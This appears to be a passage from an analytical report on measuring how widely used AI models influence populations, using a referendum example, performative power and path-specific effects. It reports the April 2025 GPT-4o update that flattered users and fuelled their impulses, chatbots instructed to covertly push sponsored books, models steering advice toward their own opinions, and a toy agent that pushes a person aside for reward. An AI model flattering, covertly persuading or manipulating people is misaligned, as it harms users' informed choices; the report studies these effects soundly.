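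Companies also decide for themselves what counts as use. The one billion active users OpenAI announced in July 2026 covered all its products, including its programming tool Codex, according to CTV News. Outside estimates can differ considerably from the companies' own. According to The News in Data, the research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users in May 2026. Google announced 900 million that month.

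Even figures from the same company may not be comparable over time. OpenAI reported more than 50 million paying subscribers in February 2026 and more than 100 million in December. Faisal (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that only the later number includes business plans.

A user isn't necessarily a separate person, either. OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT* acknowledges this in a footnote, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026). The study counts logged-in users by account and other visitors by cookie, a small file stored in the browser. Someone may therefore count twice if they have two accounts, or if they visit without logging in from both a phone and a laptop. The method can also undercount, for example when a family shares one account. It isn't clear whether OpenAI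 still counts this way, and Radar Digital found no reliable public estimate of how many distinct people the 1.2 billion represents.

These faults are probably not the main source of uncertainty about influence. If the average person appeared 1.2 times in OpenAI's count, the 1.2 billion users would be one billion people. Google's figure for Gemini is about 36% higher than Sensor Tower's. Errors of this size are small compared with a tenfold uncertainty about how many users see the relevant content or how long its effect lasts.

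With API use, the number of people reached may be entirely unknown. According to Rijo, Google reports that developers' traffic to its models has reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, but that figure can't be converted into a number of readers. At 500 tokens per answer, it would be 64 million answers a minute. If the traffic came from software agents that used five million tokens per task, it would be 6,400 tasks a minute, and perhaps nobody would read most of the text.

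Public data on what people use the models for is also incomplete. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses aggregated data from individual plans, so it doesn't cover business plans. It would miss a journalist who drafts articles through her employer's account, although her use may affect more people than most users' does.

### Effects in opposite directions

The total so far assumes that every answer pushes voters the same way. Suppose instead that half of the million answers lean toward A and half toward B. A neutral answer leaves a voter with a 50% chance of voting for A. An answer leaning toward A raises that chance by one percentage point, and an answer leaning toward B lowers it by one. The model has then changed every voter's probability, but A's expected number of votes is the same as if every answer had been neutral.

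There are two ways of adding up these effects. If eᵢ is the effect on voter i, positive when it favours A and negative when it favours B, then:

Signed sum = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

Absolute sum = |e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|

When all the answers lean toward A, the signed and absolute sums are both 10,000 votes. (The earlier figure of 20,000 was the difference between all answers leaning toward A and all leaning toward B. Here the comparison is with neutral answers.) If 60% lean toward A and 40% toward B, the signed sum falls to 2,000. If each instance picks a side at random, the signed sum will typically be only about ten votes in either direction, because random pushes largely cancel. The absolute sum remains 10,000 in both cases.

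Röttger and colleagues don't discuss cancellation, understandably, since they are mainly concerned with biases, which push in a consistent direction. But you can't tell from the number of users whether a model has such a bias. A model with a billion users and no consistent lean could have less effect on a referendum than a biased model with a million.

Which sum to use depends on what one is worried about. The result of a referendum depends on the net change in votes, so the signed sum is the right one for predicting it. The absolute sum is better for someone who objects to a model influencing voters at all, because two voters pushed in opposite directions have both been influenced, even though their votes offset each other.

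Some social effects appear in neither the signed sum nor the absolute sum. Suppose people rate a cultural practice from 0 to 10, with half of them at 2 and half at 8. One model moves everyone one point toward the middle, making their views more alike, while another moves everyone one point away from it, driving their views apart. Both models have a signed sum of zero, because the two halves move in opposite directions, and both have the same absolute sum. One of the risks in the Joint Research Centre study is that widely used models will make cultures more uniform, and detecting that requires a measure of how spread out people's views are.

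The absolute sum is also much harder to measure. An experiment usually compares a group that talked to a model with a similar group that didn't. If 51% of the first group and 50% of the second choose A, the net effect is one percentage point. The model may have moved 1% of people to A and nobody to B, or 11% to A and 10% to B. Researchers can't tell these cases apart, because they can't observe how the same person would have voted both with and without the conversation. The net effect is therefore only a minimum for the absolute sum.

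Asking people for their views before and after a conversation helps somewhat, but people often answer the same question slightly differently the second time, even if nothing has changed their minds. These random differences tend to cancel in a signed sum but accumulate in an absolute sum, so a model with no effect on anyone could appear to have moved millions of people a little. Researchers can correct for this by asking a comparison group the same questions twice without the conversation and subtracting that group's average change, though the result is still only a rough estimate of how far the model moved people.

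## Measuring what one change to the model does to a population

We can measure the influence of a shared choice, such as a change to a model's weights or standing instructions, by asking how different the whole population would be if the provider had chosen differently.

In the referendum example, this rule attributes the 20,000 votes to the one change that makes every answer lean toward A instead of B, so nobody has to work out each instance's contribution. Unlike effective empowerment, the rule also detects a lean that never varies, because it compares the model with a different version of itself.

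### The definition of performative power

A prediction is performative if it changes what it predicts. For example, when a traffic service reports that a road is empty, drivers take that road and it soon fills with cars. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy. They distinguish between a firm predicting people well by learning what they already do and doing so by steering them toward behaviour that suits the firm better.

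Performative power measures how far a firm can steer. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, had platforms such as YouTube in mind, and wanted a measure that competition authorities could use without first deciding where a market begins and ends. Their definition is:

P = sup (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))], where the supremum runs over all actions f in F, and the sum over all people u in U

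- U is the population, and |U| is the number of people in it.
- F is the set of actions the firm could take at a given moment, such as the versions of a model it could deploy, and f is one of them.
- z(u) describes person u as things stand, for example by how many hours she spends watching a certain kind of video. z_f(u) describes her as she would be if the firm took action f.
- dist is a distance between the two descriptions, such as the difference in hours.
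- E is the expected value, which averages over chance in how people respond.
- sup is the supremum, which here means the largest average change that any action in F can produce or come arbitrarily close to producing.

For the referendum, let z(u) be the probability that voter u chooses A. It is 0.49 while the answers lean toward B and 0.51 after the switch. The distance is 0.02 for every voter, so the average is also 0.02. If no other action available to the provider produces a larger average distance, P is 0.02.

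The result depends on z being a probability. If z were the ballot itself, the formula would measure how often a voter's ballot differs between the two situations. If each vote were decided by a fresh coin toss in each situation, about half the ballots would differ, and P would be about 0.5 even though A gains only 20,000 votes.

P is an average, so it doesn't measure how many people the model reaches. A model with ten readers and a model with a billion both score 0.02 if each reader responds in the same way. Multiplying by the number of readers gives 0.2 votes for ten readers, 20,000 for a million and 20 million for a billion. P must be multiplied by the size of the population it was averaged over. If the million readers belong to an electorate of ten million and the others are unaffected, P for the whole electorate is 0.002, and multiplying it by ten million again gives 20,000 votes.

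P also depends on where the provider starts. If the answers are neutral today, leaning toward A or B moves each voter by only 0.01, so P is half as large even though the provider has the same options. Hardt and colleagues prove that the populations resulting from any two available actions, such as leaning toward A and leaning toward B, can be at most 2P apart. Like the absolute sum, P ignores direction.

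### Monopoly, personalisation and competition

Hardt and colleagues study what makes P large or small in a simplified market where people change something about themselves to get a favourable decision from an algorithm. For example, a woman who makes videos may shorten them so that a platform will recommend them. If a recommendation is worth 10 to her and her best alternative elsewhere is worth 6, the platform can get her to spend at most 4, the difference between the two, on changing her videos. In general, P can't exceed a constant times this difference, so even a monopolist has no performative power if people have an equally good option outside the market.

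A single rule for everyone rarely uses up the whole surplus. If the platform recommends only videos under ten minutes, someone who already makes nine-minute videos doesn't have to change anything. Hardt and colleagues prove that performative power reaches its maximum when a monopolist can set a different rule for each person.

This result seems relevant to chatbots, which write a separate answer for each reader. For example, statistics might move half of the voters by four points and have no effect on the rest, while personal stories do the reverse. A model that gives everyone statistics would move the average voter by two points. A model that identifies which kind of voter it is talking to, and argues accordingly, would move the average by four. A single change to the weights can produce either behavior, so a choice shared across all readers can still give them different answers.

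More surprisingly, if two firms offer perfect substitutes and people always pick whichever treats them better, each firm's performative power can fall to zero. A similar result holds for prices in economics, where two competing sellers are enough to remove all market power.

I would not expect this to hold for slanted answers, and the report's referendum shows why.

In the simplified market, people can tell which firm treats them better and leave the other. But a voter who reads a slightly slanted answer may not notice the slant and so may have no reason to switch.

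Hardt and colleagues also consider firms that divide the users evenly. Each firm has a monopolist's power divided by the number of firms, but if they all collude, together they have as much power as a monopolist. The 5,000 small companies fit this pattern. If they all run the same open weights with the same lean, the effect is as large as if they had colluded, even if none of them knows about the others.

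### Measuring power from outside the firm

Nobody can try every action in F, but P is the largest effect of any of them, so the effect of a single action gives a lower bound on P. Hardt and colleagues apply this to the order in which a platform displays things. In an earlier study of search advertising, Narayanan and Kalyanam found that showing an advertisement first instead of second produced 0.0048 more clicks per display. P is therefore at least 0.0048, which is small in absolute terms but about 21% of the average click rate in the second position.

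Estimating the effect on a population from the effect on one viewer requires assuming that what one viewer sees doesn't affect what another does. This holds in the referendum example because the voters decide without consulting each other. Real voters talk to each other, so a change that reaches all of them could have a larger or smaller effect than an experiment on a few would suggest.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured a search engine's power without the company's help. They built a browser extension that intercepted each results page and rearranged it at random before displaying it, usually within 40 milliseconds. Some searches kept the original order, while others had the first result swapped with the second or third, or had advertisements and shopping boxes hidden. Between September 2023 and January 2024, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks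 by 85 participants, almost all on Google.

Moving Google's top result down one place reduced its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On pages where a shopping box naturally appeared, the result lost 66% of its clicks when it was moved down one place and advertisements and boxes were shown above the results. The researchers contacted participants personally or by email, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone. The European Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in the UK, which makes the result more credible.

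The researchers also show how to get from clicks to a business's total traffic. Suppose 80% of a price-comparison site's visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site is one of the top two results. After slightly reducing the 66% figure, they calculate that Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic.

### Experiments on AI answers

No published study appears to apply the term "performative power" to a chatbot, but two experiments from 2026 estimate the effect of a change that a provider could make for all its users.

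Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, studied the summaries that Google's AI writes above its search results. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States and used a browser extension to remove the summaries for some of them for two weeks. Summaries appeared on about 42% of searches. On those searches, people made 0.38 clicks on ordinary results when they saw the summary and 0.61 when the extension removed it, a 38% reduction that Agarwal and Sen put at 39.8% in a later article. Averaged over all searches, showing the summaries therefore reduced clicks to other websites by roughly 0.1 per search. Participants searched just as often without the summaries and were just as satisfied. Where people went doesn't necessarily show what the summaries led them to believe.

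In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) varied a chatbot's instructions across two experiments with 2,012 frequent readers of e-books. Each participant chose a book to receive from a catalogue in which one in five books was randomly designated as sponsored. When the chatbot merely listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of participants chose one. When it was also instructed to persuade people to choose them, 61.2% did. The difference of about 34 percentage points is a lower bound on P for this population and outcome.

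That is 17 times the effect in the referendum example, but the choice of a free book is much easier to influence than a vote. Most participants gave up the book they had chosen when offered a dollar instead. The experiment still confirms that a provider can produce a large change with a few lines of instructions, without retraining the model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI made a shared choice on a far larger scale when it released an update to GPT-4o, which it soon reversed. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger or urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and acknowledged that a single default personality couldn't suit them all.

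OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the cause to training. During reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

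The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had the new weights for roughly three to five days, depending on when the update reached them.

Before launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results with those for the old one. This design is suitable for estimating performative power. But the test tracked ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns, and the update did well on these. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

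Neither of OpenAI's accounts estimates how the update changed what people did, for example whether more of them quit a job or sent an angry message. In the formula, the action is known and the population size is roughly known, but nobody published a measurement of the relevant z. The update quite possibly had a negligible effect on most users and a serious effect on a few, which an average would hide.

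### Copies that run the same procedure

In these examples a company makes the shared choice. Under functional decision theory, a theory of rational choice, the instances may also make a shared choice. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents the theory as an alternative to causal decision theory, under which an agent chooses the act with the best consequences. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) explains that an agent following functional decision theory asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome, instead of which physical action would.

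The difference matters when several systems run the same function. Two calculators of the same design show the same sum for the same numbers. Neither affects the other, but if the function gave a different result, both displays would show that result. Supporters of functional decision theory call this relation subjunctive dependence.

The argument applies to the referendum because all one million instances run the same weights. Reasoning that leads one instance to lean toward A will lead the others to do so when they face the same question. An instance deciding how to answer is therefore deciding how all of them answer, and it should treat 20,000 votes as depending on its decision, rather than a fiftieth of a vote.

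A causal decision theorist would reply that the instance affects only its own reader. If someone changed one answer, the other 999,999 would stay the same. The answers resemble each other because the same weights produce them, and a measure of influence is supposed to exclude similarity that comes from a common cause. A woman who decides to vote may infer that thousands of people who think like her are voting too, but her decision adds only one vote.

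Philosophers have not generally accepted functional decision theory. Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, thinks their account is wrong (*On Functional Decision Theory*). *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* says many people in the "rationality community", a largely online movement, take the theory very seriously, while academic decision theorists do not.

Both sides of the dispute can agree that changing the weights moves 20,000 votes and that changing one answer moves 0.02 votes. They disagree about which of these effects an instance should consider when it decides. Someone could accept functional decision theory as advice to the instance and still record the instance's causal influence as 0.02 votes.

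The comparison with calculators is also imperfect. Voters word their questions differently, and a chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so two instances may answer even the same question differently. The instances share a rule that assigns probabilities to possible answers. The argument therefore works best for features that persist across different wordings and random choices, such as a consistent lean. How consistent models are is an empirical question.

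### The firm's power or the model's

Hardt and colleagues attribute performative power to the firm, as does *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025), which describes it as "an institution's ability to steer users' behavior". A chatbot's influence is easy to attribute to the model instead, because the model writes the words that persuade people.

The bookshop experiment offers some evidence for the firm. Salvi and colleagues gave the same instructions to five models from different companies, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found no significant differences between models in how often people chose sponsored books. The effect seems to have come mainly from the instructions, although all five models had to be able to follow them.

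Influence can also arise without any such instruction. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that language models covertly steer advice toward their own opinions, and OpenAI did not intend GPT-4o to become sycophantic. Performative power depends on what a firm could change, not on what it intends, so unintended influence still counts as the firm's, even if it sounds natural to call it the model's.

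Calculating P for the model itself requires a list of the actions open to it. If the weights and instructions determine how the model behaves, the list has one entry, its current behaviour, and P is zero. If the list contains every text the model could write, P may be very large, but the model would almost never produce most of those texts. Neither number is very informative, so performative power seems a much better measure for firms than for models.

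More than one firm may hold this power. Suppose a developer can reverse the lean by retraining the weights, and the company that runs the app can reverse it by editing the instructions. Each has a P of 0.02, or 20,000 votes. Adding the two would give 40,000, although reversing the lean can change at most 20,000 votes. Performative power measures what each party could do, so these figures are not shares of a total.

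### Which changes to allow

Adding an action to F can only raise P or leave it the same, so P depends heavily on which actions the analyst allows. If the provider of the B-leaning model may only make its answers neutral, P is 0.01. If the provider may reverse the lean, P is 0.02, and if it may also invent a scandal about one side, P could be far higher. Hardt and colleagues leave open how best to choose F in a given market. They also caution that power is different from harm, so a high P is a reason to investigate a firm, not proof that it has hurt anyone. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues chose to test modest changes that a search engine could easily make, which keeps their lower bound plausible.

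This dependence can be useful, because laws also restrict what firms may do. In the bookshop experiment, labelling the sponsored books and warning people about promotion reduced the share who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A law requiring labels might therefore do little to reduce a firm's performative power. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent reduced the share to 40.7%, but fewer people noticed any bias. A firm that wanted to avoid detection would have less power than one that didn't care, though still much more than one that only put sponsored books first.

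The baseline matters as much as the list of actions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compared a model steered toward manipulation, the same kind of model without steering, and a set of flip cards. On public policy, both models influenced people more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Measuring only the effect of steering would therefore have shown no clear influence on this topic, even though replacing the cards with a chatbot influenced people considerably. On financial questions, the steered model strengthened existing beliefs in more people than the unsteered model did.

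An analyst also has to decide whether to include actions that a firm couldn't keep up for long. The European Commission's investigation of Google included an experiment on Bing that had to stop after a week because the results had become noticeably worse, and the sycophantic version of GPT-4o lasted only days. Excluding such actions makes sense when the outcome is a habit that takes years to form, but it could be a mistake for a referendum, because a change that lasts a few days may cover the whole vote.

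## Stopping the count at the reader's own decision

When a provider switches its model's lean from B to A, the expected vote for A rises by 20,000. Each voter still reads the answer, weighs it against whatever else she knows, and decides. Under the last of the four rules, her vote therefore counts as her own influence on the referendum. The model's influence extends only to what she read, and perhaps to what she came to believe, so its reach in votes is zero.

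Stopping the count at the reader's own decision will appeal to anyone who dislikes treating a reader's judgement as a mere physical hazard. It also keeps the count from growing forever. *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (Woodward, 2006) discusses an example in which the philosopher David Lewis imagines writing a strong letter of recommendation. The letter gets someone a job, the losing candidate takes a job elsewhere, and both marry different people than they otherwise would have. Without the letter, their children would never have been born, and so would never have died. If influence includes everything that would have gone differently, Lewis's letter influenced all those lives and deaths, and every letter that a chatbot helps to write has the same kind of influence.

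### Voluntary acts in the law

In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave an influential account of where such a chain ends. A fire needs oxygen, but people ordinarily say the dropped cigarette caused it. Hart and Honoré concluded that, from all the necessary conditions, people pick out abnormal events and voluntary human acts as causes. As Summers (2018) explains in *Commonsense causation in the law*, they held that an earlier event no longer counts as the cause after "the free deliberate and informed act or omission of a human being" who intends to exploit the situation.

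In one of Hart and Honoré's cases, A throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. The flames are about to die out when B, who has nothing to do with A, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say B caused the forest fire. If a light breeze had revived the flames instead, they would say A caused it.

They relied on their own sense of how people talk, which critics considered weak evidence. Psychologists have since tested the claim. McClure and colleagues gave versions of the bracken story to people, who rated a person who fanned the flames as a more important cause than a wind that did the same. In later experiments, people preferred voluntary causes even when the human act and the natural event were equally likely to produce the result.

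British judges have applied the principle strictly. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords held that someone who supplies an illegal drug is never guilty of manslaughter if the buyer, a fully informed and responsible adult, freely takes it and dies.

Honoré later gave, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, a further reason for the cut-off. A student who passes an exam owes something to her parents, her teachers, her doctor and whoever paid her grant. If the success belonged equally to all of them, it would not be especially hers, and people would lose part of their sense of who they are. The same could be said of someone who plans a new career with a chatbot's help and then succeeds in it.

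These arguments fit advice less well than they seem to. A's cigarette gave B no reason to fetch petrol, whereas an answer about the referendum gives a voter reasons to choose one side. Hart and Honoré discussed influence between people separately, as "interpersonal transactions". Honoré points out that courts often hold people responsible for advising or encouraging someone else to do harm, so the recipient's free choice doesn't always clear the adviser.

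Everyday judgements about causes also depend on rules of conduct, which makes them a poor basis for counting influence. Summers describes an experiment by Knobe and Fraser in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving none. Both usually take pens, but only the assistant is allowed to. Participants agreed that the professor caused the shortage and disagreed that the assistant did. Similarly, if a country banned chatbots from taking sides in referendums, people would probably see a model that favoured one side as more of a cause than before, even though it moved the same number of votes.

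### Models as libraries and markets

Another argument for stopping at the reader is that a model can't have influence of its own. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models are a technology that lets people use information other people have accumulated, and that it is a mistake to view them primarily as intelligent agents. They mainly compare the models to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies. *AI as Social Technology*, an essay that builds on this work, calls it a "category error" to treat such models as early versions of agents with motives of their own.

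If they are right, a voter's asking a model about the referendum is more like visiting a library than consulting a person. Any influence would then seem to belong to the people whose writing the model draws on, the company that runs it and the voter herself, though this conclusion is an inference from their view.

The inference is a reason not to attribute the influence to the model, but it is not a reason to stop counting at the reader. The printing press greatly changed religion and politics, almost entirely through people who decided for themselves what to believe. Markets affect prices even though every buyer chooses freely. Farrell and colleagues treat the effects of these technologies as a separate question. Their view fits at least as well with performative power, which counts the change across the whole population and attributes it to the firm.

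### Free choices and predictable totals

A voter's choice can be voluntary and still depend on the advice. In the simplest sense, an event depends on a cause if it happens with the cause and would not have happened without it. Woodward argues that our judgements about causes also reflect sensitivity. A causal link is sensitive if modest changes in the circumstances would break it. Shooting someone through the heart at close range causes death in almost any circumstances, so that link is insensitive. The link between Lewis's letter and a particular person's death generations later is extremely sensitive, because it would have broken if one of that person's great-grandparents had left a bar a little earlier.

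According to Woodward, people give special weight to whether other people's choices could break the link between an action and its outcome. In one case he discusses, Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot down Suzy, and Suzy goes on to bomb her target. The bombing depends on what Billy did, but many people hesitate to say he caused it, partly because Suzy could have changed her mind. Halpern and Pearl suggest that people would hesitate less if preprogrammed drones replaced Suzy and the enemy pilot, and Woodward thinks they are probably right. Similarly, if voters handed their ballots to software that always followed the model's recommendation, few people would object to counting those votes as the model's influence.

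On this account, a free decision makes a causal link more sensitive, but the link may still exist. Woodward argues that the most sensitive links, which he doesn't insist on calling causes, differ from ordinary cases of causation in a way that matters, particularly for control. For example, a poisoner who doesn't know what the victim has eaten should choose a poison that works regardless of diet.

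The referendum shows how a link can be sensitive for each person and insensitive for the population. An answer leaning toward A leaves a 49% chance that the voter chooses B, so it gives the provider almost no control over that person's vote. But if all one million answers lean toward A, option A will almost certainly get between 508,500 and 511,500 votes. If they all lean toward B, A will almost certainly get between 488,500 and 491,500, so the provider can decide which option wins by choosing which way the answers lean.

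Woodward makes a related point about gases, though he doesn't discuss advice to large numbers of readers. The second law of thermodynamics has exceptions, yet it holds for almost every possible arrangement of the molecules in an ordinary quantity of gas. The comparison has limits because, unlike molecules, many readers can react to the same news. A scandal could change many voters' minds at once, and a report that the model was biased could make them all stop trusting it. The total is predictable only while the average reader responds in roughly the same way.

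Hart and Honoré held that a voluntary act can break the causal chain even when the act was natural and probable, so showing that readers are predictable doesn't refute them. Every voter in the referendum may have good reasons and deserve full credit for her vote, but a list of the voters' reasons wouldn't explain why A got about 510,000 votes instead of 490,000.

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "cause" for several purposes. Honoré distinguishes between using causes to predict what will happen, to explain what did happen, and to decide what someone is responsible for. The cut-off at a voluntary act applies to explanation and responsibility, though some critics doubt that it applies even to responsibility. Someone predicting what would happen if a provider changed its model has no reason to leave out the readers' responses. The cut-off makes more sense for someone deciding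 whom to praise or blame for a particular vote.

Even when judging responsibility, testing the influence on one reader at a time can miss a large total effect. Under the "adequate cause" theory, long the standard view in German civil law, an act causes harm only if it significantly raises the probability of that harm. Raising a voter's probability of choosing A from 49% to 51% would probably fail this test. If a model did this to a million voters and each case failed, the roughly 20,000 extra votes for A would have no cause under the theory.

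### Informing, advising and manipulating

Hart and Honoré's principle applies only to acts that are free, deliberate and informed, and a model can affect whether a reader's decision is any of these. It helps to separate three kinds of influence:

- **Informing** gives a reader true and relevant facts and leaves her to judge what they mean for her.
- **Advising** recommends an option, so the reader also has to judge how far to trust the source.
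- **Manipulating** changes what she does by misleading her or getting around her judgement, for example with a false claim, a concealed motive or an appeal to panic.

Honoré similarly says that people who coerce or deceive others would naturally count as having caused what those others do, whereas advice and encouragement create a weaker connection. This makes sense if the reader's own judgement breaks the causal chain. A voter who believes an invented story about option B may reason carefully, but the false story has already determined her conclusion. Stopping the count at her decision would treat the readers whom the model deceived most successfully as the most independent.

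Advice and manipulation are hard to tell apart in practice. A model could favour option A by giving four true points for it and only one of the four equally good points for option B. The answer would contain no factual errors, but it would give the reader a distorted picture. Whether this is advice or manipulation may depend on whether the model presents the answer as a neutral summary. In the bookshop experiment, some people used a chatbot that hid its intent to sell sponsored books. They chose freely in the ordinary sense, but they didn't know about that intent, and most of them would have wanted to.

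### Counting each route separately

We can report influence that passes through a reader as a separate number instead of arguing about whether to count it. This number is a path-specific effect, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined in 2001. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) restates his definition. A path-specific effect measures how much a change in a cause alters an outcome when the change travels only along chosen routes, and everything on the other routes behaves as if the cause had not changed.

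Suppose a health app uses a model that can recommend a flu vaccination and also book an appointment. Its output can affect whether a patient gets vaccinated by two routes:

Output → outcome (the app books the appointment)

Output → patient's belief → outcome (the patient decides that vaccination is worthwhile)

Let x be an output that recommends vaccination and books the appointment, and let x₀ be a default output that does neither. M(x) is what the patient believes after output x, and Y(x, M) is the probability that she gets vaccinated, given the output and her belief. Then:

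Effect by the direct route = Y(x, M(x₀)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀))

Effect through belief = Y(x₀, M(x)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀))

With some invented probabilities of vaccination, the calculation looks like this:

| | Belief without the recommendation | Belief after the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No appointment | 40% | 50% |
| Appointment booked | 55% | 70% |

The total effect is 30 percentage points, from 40% to 70%. The direct route accounts for 15 points, because booking an appointment for a patient whose belief hasn't changed raises the probability from 40% to 55%. The route through belief accounts for 10 points, from 40% to 50%. The remaining 5 points arise only when both routes are active, since a convinced patient is more likely to act on her belief if she already has an appointment. There is no more reason to attribute these 5 points to one route than to the other, so an analyst should report them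 separately.

Stopping at the reader's decision means counting only the direct route, which gives 15 points here. In the referendum, the model can't vote, so its direct effect is zero and all 20,000 votes come through voters' beliefs. People could accept these figures whether they think the voters or the model deserve the credit.

### Three patients

Now suppose the app can only answer questions, so it can influence what happens only through what patients believe. Three patients ask it about the flu vaccine.

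The first user has a vaccination appointment that afternoon and firmly intends to keep it. The app recommends vaccination, and he goes. He believes and does the same things he would have without the recommendation, so its effect is zero under every rule. Honoré notes that people often describe advice as contributing to a decision even when they can't show that the person would have decided differently without it. That may be a reasonable way to talk, but a company that counted every recommendation its users followed would overstate its influence, perhaps by a lot.

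The second patient wants to be vaccinated but thinks she can't afford it. The app correctly tells her that the vaccine is free at her age, and she goes. Without the app she would have stayed at home, so the effect through belief is one vaccination. She acted freely, deliberately and with better information than before, so under Hart and Honoré's principle the vaccination is her own doing. This seems to be the strongest case for stopping at the reader. If we treated all influence through belief as a loss of the reader's control, then the more an encyclopaedia taught people, the more it would seem to control them.

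The third patient plans to be vaccinated until the app tells him, falsely, that the vaccine is dangerous for anyone taking his blood pressure tablets. He stays at home, so there is one fewer vaccination. His decision was not informed, so the count should continue past it. It shouldn't matter much whether the app's error was deliberate, because the patient misses his vaccination either way. Honoré's remark about deceit concerns people who mislead others on purpose, and it is often unclear whether a model has such purposes. It is usually easier to check whether the claim was true.

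The signed effects on the three patients add up to zero, because one gained a vaccination and another lost one. An analyst could keep them from cancelling out by separating the effects through belief into those caused by true claims and those caused by false ones. The result would be one vaccination gained through true information and one lost through false information, which is more useful than the total. Selective answers would still be hard to classify.

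### Removing the reward for changing people's minds

Farquhar and colleagues use path-specific effects to change what an agent learns to do. They worry that an agent may learn during training to score better by changing people. For example, a system that recommends articles gets more clicks if its users develop narrow, predictable tastes. A designer could try to penalise bad changes in taste, but would first have to specify which tastes people ought to have.

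They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are one of their examples. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose a default action, such as recommending articles at random.
2. Estimate how the delicate part would develop under the default action.
3. Score the agent's real action as if the delicate part had developed in that way.

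An agent scored this way gains nothing by changing people's tastes, because those changes don't count toward its score. The researchers call this score a path-specific objective.

In a simple demonstration, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. With a path-specific objective, the short route is scored as if the person were still standing there, so the agent takes the long route. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent will take the short route, since it no longer has to push anyone.

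The researchers then tried the method in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. They tested three ways of estimating how users' tastes would have developed by default. All three slowed the drift in tastes without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. None of them stopped the drift, and even a system that recommended articles at random caused some.

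A path-specific objective therefore removes an incentive to influence people, but it doesn't necessarily remove the influence. A chatbot trained this way could have no incentive to change anyone's politics and still lean toward A because of some unrelated feature of its training, and its reach would still be 20,000 votes. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if unintended influence does little harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically amid many competing influences. This stability is less reassuring when a model is widely used, because a two-point change that no voter would notice in herself is enough to decide the referendum.

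Measuring the separate routes is also difficult outside a simulation. In the vaccination example, an experimenter could switch off the booking and the recommendation one at a time. This is harder in a long conversation, because the patient's second question depends on the first answer and affects both the app's actions and her beliefs. Separating the routes would require the booking to depend on one question and her beliefs on a different one. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't identify such effects over several steps, although simulations or further assumptions sometimes can.

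Beliefs are also hard to observe, and someone has to choose which ones to treat as delicate. Most people would probably treat a voter's opinion of the referendum as delicate, but not a patient's belief about the price of a vaccine. The patient's belief that the health service is well run is harder to classify, because it might affect both whether she gets vaccinated and how she votes.

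## What information theory says about many readers and about passing through a reader

Most of the figures in bits so far describe a single conversation. The same mathematics applies to a million conversations at once, and to influence that reaches the world only through a reader's decision. In both cases, the number of bits does not measure the size of the effect, which can be tiny for many bits and huge for one.

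### The referendum in bits

The following solution to the referendum example is original, although every formula in it is standard. It starts with one conversation. Engineers would call the link between the answer's lean and the reader's vote a binary symmetric channel with an error rate of 0.49, since 49% of votes go against the lean. Its capacity is:

C = 1 − h(0.49), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

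Here h(p) is the entropy of an event that happens with probability p. Since h(0.49) is about 0.99971, the capacity is about 0.00029 bits. If an answer moves the probability of a vote away from 0.5 by a small amount d, which is 0.01 here, the capacity is close to 2d²/ln 2. Doubling the effect on each reader would therefore double the shift in votes but quadruple the capacity.

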